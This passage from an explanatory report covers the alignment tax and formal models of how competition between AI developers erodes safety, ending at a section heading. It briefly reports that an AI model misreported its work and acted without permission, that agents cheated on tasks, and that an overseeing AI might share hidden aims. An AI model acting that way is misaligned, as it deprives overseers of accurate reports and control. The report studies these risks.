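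Refusing certain uses can be expensive too. Firstpost reported that Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over safeguards put a $200 million contract at risk. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web, which could deter other customers.

These losses did not deter investors. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. The company might have raised more without the restrictions, but a developer can evidently bear a considerable alignment tax and still attract investors.

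### When the tax is negative

The alignment tax is negative if alignment adds more to a product's value than it costs. This clearly happened when models were trained to follow instructions. People preferred answers from Ouyang and colleagues' smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A company that skipped this training would have had a worse product that cost more to run.

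The same can be true of honesty and reliability. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Such alignment failures can also make customers stop trusting an AI agent with their work.

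Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release better models has led developers to build better alignment tools. One example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception or sabotage. A separate model scores the results, which gives developers a number to improve. Rinehart reports that these misalignment scores fell sharply at several leading companies in 2025, even as their models became more capable.

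Protection against rare catastrophes is different, because customers seldom notice it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails can tell whether it follows instructions, but not whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon. They will probably notice the weapons filter only if it wrongly refuses a request. Developers also get less feedback, because a missing safeguard against a rare disaster may cause no trouble for years, whereas an unreliable model produces thousands of complaints.

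There is also a financial reason. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. On average it saves the world $100 million a year, far more than it costs, so the tax is negative for the world as a whole. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the developer is worth $50 billion, the safeguard saves it at most $5 million a year on average, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer still faces a positive tax.

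The two kinds of alignment overlap. A model that tries to cheat on its tasks, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack, is both dangerous and a bad product, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix the cheating.

### More capable systems

The alignment tax measured today may be a poor guide to the tax on systems more capable than the people or models overseeing them. Current methods depend on an overseer that can recognise a bad answer. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade their models' answers during training. Anthropic's newer filter uses a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to check the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model can do this because recognising instructions for a weapon is easier than writing them.

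That may not be true of a more capable system's work. Suppose an AI designs a computer chip and no engineer can tell whether it contains a deliberate flaw. The developer could have a second, equally capable AI check everything, but this might nearly double the computing power needed. In the example above, where half of the computing power goes to customers, doubling that share would leave nothing for training unless the developer raised its prices or served fewer people. The second AI might also have the same hidden aims as the first.

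Alternatively, the developer could use the system only for work that people can check. The tax would then be the value of everything else the system could have done, which would grow as the system became more capable. Rinehart is optimistic about the trend so far but warns that it may not continue at much higher levels of capability.

The tax could fall instead, as it did when Askell and colleagues tested larger models and when Anthropic redesigned its filter. Probes are especially promising because they need little compute however large the model is. But Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on conversations that another classifier had labelled as harmful or harmless, so this method also depends on having some way to detect the harm.

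A low measured tax can also be a sign that alignment has failed. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training seemed to impose very little tax on users of one model, Qwen3, in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed in those languages. They discovered this by testing whether the answers were harmful. If overseers can't judge a system's answers, they can't run that test, and they may be unable to tell whether a low-tax method works.

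## How does competition lower the safety that each developer chooses?

A developer in a race decides how much of the alignment tax to accept. In most formal models of this decision, the developer cuts safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger to itself. How much it cuts safety depends on how much safety slows it down, how many rivals it has, how much it minds losing to them, and what it knows about them.

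The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Later researchers have changed most of its assumptions, which changed some of its conclusions.

### The 2013 model

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

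A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins. For a team with *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 1, this equals the full gap in score between the least and most capable teams possible. If µ is 10, it is only a tenth of that gap, so dropping precautions rarely determines who wins.

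A change in the alignment tax has the same effect as a change in µ. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one point. If researchers halved that penalty, the teams would behave exactly as if µ had doubled, because their choices depend only on the ratio of µ to the penalty.

### When no team knows its capability

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all the teams face the same decision, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

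Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. So it gains ε*se*/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. So it loses ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

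This holds when µ is below *en*. If µ is larger, cutting corners never pays and every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5. If both teams started at 0.8, either could cut its safety by 0.01, gain about 0.008 and lose 0.005. Both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. They stop there because winning is worth less when the race is that dangerous.

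Both teams end up worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives each team's average payoff as its 1/*n* chance of succeeding itself plus the reduced value of a rival's success. At *s* = 0.5, each team averages 0.25. If both had taken every precaution, each would still have won half the time but averaged 0.5.

With five teams, *s* falls to 0.2. Taking less care raises a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but a team that wins only one race in five is rarely harmed by its own carelessness.

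### When teams know more

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful, because they will probably win anyway. The danger comes from races in which every team is weak, so that even the winner took large risks.

If everyone's capability is public, what matters is the leader's margin over the second-placed team, Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by at least Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it, where *s* is the leader's safety, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

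*s* = Δ/*e*,

so this is the most safety the leader can afford, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a narrow margin has to take large risks to stay ahead.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the total risk of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
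| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages are useful for comparing one race with another, but they are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or *e* for real developers. The last row, for example, shows what happens to the first race if the alignment tax halves.

### Does more information mean more danger?

Armstrong and colleagues find that, in their 2013 model, complete ignorance is always safest, but public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low. In the third row of the table, where enmity is 0.5, making all capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. The report's abstract leaves out this exception, as people often do when they summarise the model, and says that the more teams know, the greater the danger.

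In the third row, a leader can choose complete safety and still win if it is ahead by at least 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. With private information, no team chooses complete safety. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses only 0.67, because it can't tell how far ahead it is.

The fourth row shows the opposite pattern. When capability matters more, a risky winner becomes rare under private information, because all the teams would have to be weak at once. Under public information, only the top two teams need to be close in capability, which happens more often.

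Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Instead of the highest score always winning, the first of two states wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores and *e* is here the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". At *m* = 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one that is ahead by 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

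In the main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, and a state that can see it is far behind has no reason to take risks. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check the claim, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that build-up. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, sped up a race by showing the Americans publicly that it was close, and they put up their own satellite four months later.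 South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and did not set off a race.

These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model. The researchers chose them as illustrations, and they mostly show how fast states moved rather than how much safety they gave up.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), analyzes a race in which two states can wait until they understand a technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is very weak, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the trailing state is only somewhat behind, it gambles on a version it doesn't yet understand. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, so the closest race is not always the most dangerous.

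### Enmity and the number of rivals

In all of these models, greater enmity either raises the danger of the race or leaves it unchanged. In the 2013 model, halving enmity between two ignorant teams lowers the risk from 50% to zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because two states are already rivals or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. Building trust might help with the first cause but would do less about the second.

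Believing that rivals are careless could have a similar effect. If a developer expects a competitor to misuse a powerful AI, it sees losing to that competitor as close to a disaster, so it has a reason to take risks to win. Two developers who each consider themselves the responsible one could therefore race harder than two who consider each other equally responsible.

The effect of adding rivals differs between models. In the 2013 model, more teams always mean more danger when capabilities are either public or unknown to everyone, unless µ is so high that every team is completely safe. But when each team knows only its own capability, more teams can mean less danger. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams but only 0.5% with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low capability.

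Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that having just two rivals can be the worst case for safety. In this model, the risk of catastrophe depends on the least careful player, whether or not that player wins. The benefit of slightly looser safeguards is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more players. The downside is proportional to 1 + π/*N*, where π is the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe. If π is 0.1, the downside falls only from 1.05 to 1.02 over the same range, so players have less reason to loosen safeguards when there are more of them.

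The results differ largely because the models differ in whose mistakes can cause harm. In the 2013 model, a careless team that loses the race does no harm, so a team with many rivals has little to fear from its own carelessness, whereas in Polborn's model a team's carelessness can kill it even if it loses. But Polborn's model also always has an equilibrium in which every team is completely reckless, because a single team that becomes careful gives up a chance of winning without making anyone safer.

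### Why restricting resources can backfire

The following year, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the effect of the number of firms. In its model, each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

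When the number of firms in the model exceeds a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

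A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it can be rational for firms to race even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 100 points, and a 40% chance of going well, in which case the winner gains 100. Achieving AGI is then worth −20 points on average, so a firm with no rivals would not try. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out gets −60 on average. A firm that joins has an even chance of being the winner, so it gets −40 on average, assuming its entry doesn't change the danger. Both firms therefore race and expect to lose 40 points each, although they would lose nothing if neither took part.

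The critical number of firms also matters for policy because it affects whether limiting computing power would make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of doom, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power would then delay AGI but could make catastrophe more likely. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk, so the same limit would make AGI safer as well as later.

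A government that wants to restrict computing power would need to know whether the number of frontier developers is above or below the critical number. The critical number depends on how valuable and how dangerous AGI is, and people disagree widely about both, so counting the developers isn't enough. Even in a market with few firms, a limit on computing power could be worthwhile if outside researchers used the extra time to make AI safer.

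Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer approach. If rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, and everyone may be better off. This suggests a self-interested reason for a company to ask for regulation, since a common rule would relieve the pressure on it to sacrifice safety.

### Is there a single winner?

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be powerful enough to end the race. No AI has done this so far, and followers still match the leading companies within months.

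If several developers can share the rewards, a small lead is worth less, so there is less pressure to cut corners on safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Developers act on what they believe about the race. If they think the first company to automate AI research will be impossible to catch, they will behave as though there were a single winner, whether or not they are right. The history of the atomic bomb fits this. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and the American and British governments were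 confident that a bomb was possible. The United States then spent heavily to build one quickly, and later tested it although some of its physicists still worried that the test might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims about rapid, certain progress could create the same pressure without good reason.

### Does all safety cost performance?

In the 2013 model, every increase in safety lowers a team's score. That assumption fits protection against rare catastrophes, but not alignment work that also improves the product, such as training a model to follow instructions. Competition could therefore make ordinary products more reliable while weakening safeguards against catastrophe.

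Stafford and colleagues found that lowering the alignment tax can increase danger, although the model implies that it never does. They call this effect risk compensation. If the most powerful version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have used a weaker version, or waited, may decide to deploy the powerful one. This puts pressure on its rival to take more risks too. Small safety improvements can therefore increase the total danger, although beyond a certain point further improvements reduce it. In AI, a moderately effective safeguard could have the same effect if it led a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

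### Do developers choose only once?

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once, without seeing the others' choices. Real developers can watch each other and speed up or slow down in response.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for this. Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The danger of racing is summarised by an "effective hazard", λ, and there are three cases:

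- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level cannot keep to a safe pace permanently.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.
- In between, both are equilibria, so what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because each firm has more to lose if the other responds by racing. Faster safety research also helps, because it reduces how much a firm can gain by exceeding the safe speed.

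Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain here, because a firm that can hide its internal AI models until it deploys them can build up a lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms decide when to stop for good. If each firm learns only slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. Faster detection generally helps, but it can also tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

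These results don't contradict the 2013 model, because they concern a different kind of information. In the 2013 model, developers learn how capable their rivals are before making a single, final decision, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models they learn what their rivals are doing in time to respond. In practice, one announcement can provide both kinds of information. If a developer publishes the test scores of an unreleased model, its rivals learn whether it has kept to an agreed pace, but also how close the race is. Transparency is therefore more likely to help where developers are still exercising some restraint than where they are already racing as fast as they can.

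### The dangerous follower

The most important limit of the 2013 model is its assumption, stated in a footnote, that only the winning team's AI can cause a disaster, so what the other teams were building no longer matters in the model once one team has won.

Suppose that two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, that both numbers are public, and that enmity is 0.5. The leader is far enough ahead that it can choose complete safety, and the model puts the risk of disaster at zero. Yet the formulas that Emery-Xu and colleagues derive for this case imply that the follower chooses a safety level of only 0.5, which would mean an even chance of disaster if it finished its AI. The follower never finishes in the model, but a real follower a few months behind would eventually finish its AI too.

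Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's safety counts equally, the risk for two ignorant teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 rises from 50% to 75% in the limit where the highest score always wins. Each team receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. But their model still averages the two safety levels into a single chance of disaster. To represent a safe winner followed by a separate, unsafe system, a model must let each developer add its own hazard, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* does.

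## How much does one developer's restraint achieve if rivals carry on?

If one of three leading developers almost stopped its capability research while the other two chose their own pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall by only about a quarter as much as if all three slowed down together. This estimate comes from Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models every developer as adding to a hazard that threatens all of them.

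### A shared danger and a private prize

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. It chooses its research share only once, and safety research always gets 5%.

The hazard depends on how capable the systems are, how fast they are improving and how much developers have learned about safety. Slower development gives developers more time for safety research before each new level of capability, but they also spend more months at each level. With the paper's inputs, a month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8%, so delay reduces the total danger. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and nobody in the model would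 have a reason to slow down.

The developers also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. At κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5, so a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of every developer.

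### When a developer accepts another month of delay

Each developer tries to maximise

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where *H* is the total hazard over the period. The second applies a monthly discount rate *r* to a payoff that arrives after *T* months. In the third, Π is the prize, *p* is the developer's chance of winning it, and *B* is what the company is worth without it.

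Let *V* be the amount by which *H* falls if all *N* developers take one more month. Now suppose they are level and one of them considers taking the extra month alone:

- It produces only 1/*N* of the hazard, so *H* falls by *V*/*N*.
- Its payoff arrives a month later, which costs it *r*.
- Its chance of winning falls by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a fraction of everything it expects to receive, this costs κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

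The developer accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

If a common rule makes all the developers wait, the hazard falls by the full *V* and nobody's chance of winning changes. The delay is then worthwhile for them as a group if *V* ≥ *r*.

With three developers, *r* = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing developer's threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. If an extra month would lower *H* by 0.02, or 2%, all three developers would gain by taking it together, but none would take it alone.

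### How much a common rule achieves

Gan compares a race between developers to a rule that sets the same research share for all of them. This share maximises the developers' combined payoff, which excludes AI's benefits and harms to everyone else.

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
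| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The 50% research share is Gan's own assumption.

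The model assumes that each developer's computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, even a research share of 0.06% would be more than three times the computing power that a racing developer used for research at the start.

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality reinforce each other. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the risk would be 12%. If developers still competed for it but each counted all the hazard from its own research, instead of a third, the risk would be 33%. Removing the contest first therefore closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%.

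Adding developers speeds up the race. Two developers would put 11% of their computing power into research, with a 53% risk, while four or five would put in 95%, with an 81% risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a more divided industry favours speed, but the firms in their model share a fixed pool of resources. Here each developer keeps its own computing power, and the pressure comes from having more rivals to take the prize from.

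The race also disappears in the model if every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer's research moves the whole industry forward, so each has the same reasons to slow down as under a common rule. Delaying publication would restore some of the head start, and keeping research private would restore the incentive to race. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings.

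### What happens when only one slows down

To measure the effect of unilateral restraint, Gan fixed one developer's research share and let the other two choose theirs in response.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one developer slows down | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
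| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the improvement comes from the restrained developer's own systems. If it cut its research to 0.06% and its rivals stayed at 50%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 61%. The remaining four points or so of the improvement come from the rivals slowing down as well.

A common rule that delays every developer by a year lowers the risk to 47%, while one developer nearly stopping lowers it only to 57%. The common rule is also much easier on that developer. According to the model's formulas, a developer that alone cut its research to 0.06% would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. A company would find this hard to justify to its shareholders, because its expected payoff would be about a fifth lower than in the race, even after counting the lower risk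 of catastrophe, while each rival's would roughly double.

Rivals don't always slow down in response. When one developer drops back, the others become more likely to win, and this affects them in two ways:

- An extra month of speed may now be worth more, because it changes the odds most in a close contest between two.
- Each rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe and less of the prize left to gain.

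For small amounts of restraint, the second effect is stronger and rivals slow down if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2). If it is smaller, they speed up. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is the ratio in the main example, so a little restraint there produces no response, although a lot makes rivals slow down. With five it is 15, so one developer's modest restraint makes the other four speed up if the prize is worth less than fifteen times the rest of a company.

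### Why developers give back some of the safety gain

To test whether requiring more safety work from everyone could avoid the problem of speed, Gan raised the share of computing power every developer used for safety and left the rest for capability research and customers.

| Computing power used for safety | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
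| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety work lowers the risk, but racing developers respond by going faster. They speed up until one more month of delay would lower the hazard by 8.3%. Extra safety work leaves less hazard for delay to remove, so at their old speed another month would lower it by less than that. When safety work takes 25% of their computing power, they put all the rest into research and serve no customers.

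In another calculation, developers learn a quarter more from each month of safety research. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if they kept the same speed. But racing developers would increase their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Across several such improvements, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

The offset resembles the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues described between states, except that here safety improvements still reduce the danger overall. They are worth having even without a limit on speed, though they help less than they first appear to. The same is true of agreements such as the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

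### How far to trust the numbers

For the 8.3% threshold, Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research and worked out how strong the contest must be to make them do so, rather than measuring competitive pressure independently. The estimated benefit of delay also rests on a guess, by the AI Futures Project, that a system of independent risk assessments could lower the risk from 75% to around 40%. Gan used the 40% as the result of a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, and calculated from it how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous.

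If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of the main case's 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. A racing developer then accepts another month only if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7%. That threshold is about seven times the common rule's, compared with 33 times in the main case. The contest explains 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders of removal, down from 65%. The paper doesn't repeat the experiment with one restrained developer at the 25% risk. By the model's formulas, if one developer slowed to the common rule's pace and the other two didn't respond, the risk would fall from 25% to about 18.5%, just under a third of the rule's benefit.

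The calibration breaks down under four conditions:

- Takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.
- The risk at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- A year's pause at the start lowers the 75% risk only to about 49% or higher.
- More than about 79% of the hazard comes from having capable systems in use, as opposed to training stronger ones.

In each case, no strength of contest would make developers settle on a 50% research share. They still race if takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months and the contest is as strong as in the main example, putting 95% of their computing power into research. A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure, and delay is worth less.

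Two of these limits may matter in practice. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10%. That is below 11.8%, but the model's figure should be higher than an overall estimate because it applies only to a takeoff at full speed. The 18 months may also be too long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. A takeoff that began after the update was published and ended before 2028 would last less than 14 months, close to the point where the calibration fails.

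### When two firms can both hold back

The developers in Gan's model choose a speed only once, so unlike real companies, they cannot reward a rival for holding back or punish it for not doing so. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but thought it would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange.

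Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examines when two firms could hold back without anyone enforcing it. As before, *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and zero otherwise.

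Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the safe limit. If both keep to the safe speed, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Racing pays better if λ is less than the extra growth, (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the lower of the two boundaries given earlier. Below that boundary, restraint breaks down because a firm that races does at least as well as it would in a two-sided race, whatever the other firm does.

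If one firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race forever, it gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth by holding to the safe speed and avoids a hazard of λ. When λ is larger, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival won't. Purely selfish unilateral restraint can therefore make sense in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but only if the technology is very dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar threshold for two countries. Above it, a front-runner that fears catastrophe and is likely to win pauses while the other country continues.

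One case between the two boundaries has α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Two level firms then each receive 0.400 per unit of current profit if both keep to the safe speed, and 0.345 if both race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead receives only 0.340 if it slows down until a constantly racing rival catches up. Each firm therefore prefers mutual restraint to a race, but prefers a race to holding back alone.

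Firms can sustain restraint in this middle range by threatening to race forever if either exceeds the safe speed. In another equilibrium, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then they advance together. This requires a careful leader to give up its lead. If the leader is already far beyond the safe limit, it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Greater danger favours restraint in both of these papers, but not in every model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race in which a catastrophe costs every player the same. The cost cancels out when a player compares its options, so a higher cost doesn't discourage racing. It even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy a technology they expect to make them worse off. The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions about whether a developer can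 lower its own risk by slowing down. If a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, the danger gives a developer no reason to wait.

### Hidden progress and distrust

To see how much secrecy weakens restraint, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm that breaks away can build up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. With a constant hazard, breaking away is worth

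(1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/(*k* + β(1 − *g*)), where *k* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ.

The first part is the firm's profit before its rival reacts, and the second is its profit in the race that follows. Restraint lasts only if the total is no more than the value of continued pacing, which is 0.4 with the numbers above. The longest lag that allows restraint is about 0.27 units of time at λ = 0.75 and about 0.61 at λ = 0.9. One unit is the time in which a firm at top speed would multiply its profit roughly sevenfold if its rival stood still. Once λ reaches 1, restraint is possible with any lag, because breaking away is too dangerous to be worthwhile even in secret.

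These numbers are a poor guide to how many months of secrecy would be too many in practice, but they suggest that shortening the lag would help. Firms could do this by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal models and report progress before deployment. A firm that broke away would then gain less before its rival responded.

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and one firm's visible stop can end the race. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. If its rival stops, the firm will prefer to stop too. The rival knows this, so it can stop without fearing that the firm will continue. Earlier in the race, when another month might add 3% to profits and carry only a 1% chance of disaster, the firm would carry on alone if its rival stopped.

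The argument requires both firms to see each other's decisions immediately and to trust each other to respond rationally. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that might be the kind of firm that never stops, whatever the danger. If each firm thinks this is likely, both race until disaster. At an intermediate level of trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. So a developer can keep a race going if others know, or merely suspect, that it dismisses the danger.

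### What both models leave out

In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a developer can be more careful only by slowing down. Gan gives every developer the same safety share, and Fudenberg and Koh have both firms depend on the same safety research, which advances by itself. Neither model includes a developer whose systems are safer than its rivals' at the same speed. A developer with a better alignment method would reduce the hazard from its own systems without falling behind, and could lower the risk for everyone by sharing the method.

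In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger also depends only on the more advanced firm, so a careless follower adds no hazard until it takes the lead. If a follower with weaker safeguards could cause a catastrophe from second place, the leader's restraint would be less effective than it is in the model. The model has only two firms. With more, each would have to watch several rivals, and carrying out the threat to race after a breach would also punish the firms that had kept their word.

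Both models include only the developers' own losses, not the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry. Developers that cared about those people, or had to compensate them, would have more reason to hold back. Gan's model also leaves out revenue from serving customers. In practice, a developer that moves computing power from research to customers can earn money from it immediately, so slowing down would cost less than the model implies.

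## Do developers cut safety when they compete, or can competition reward it?

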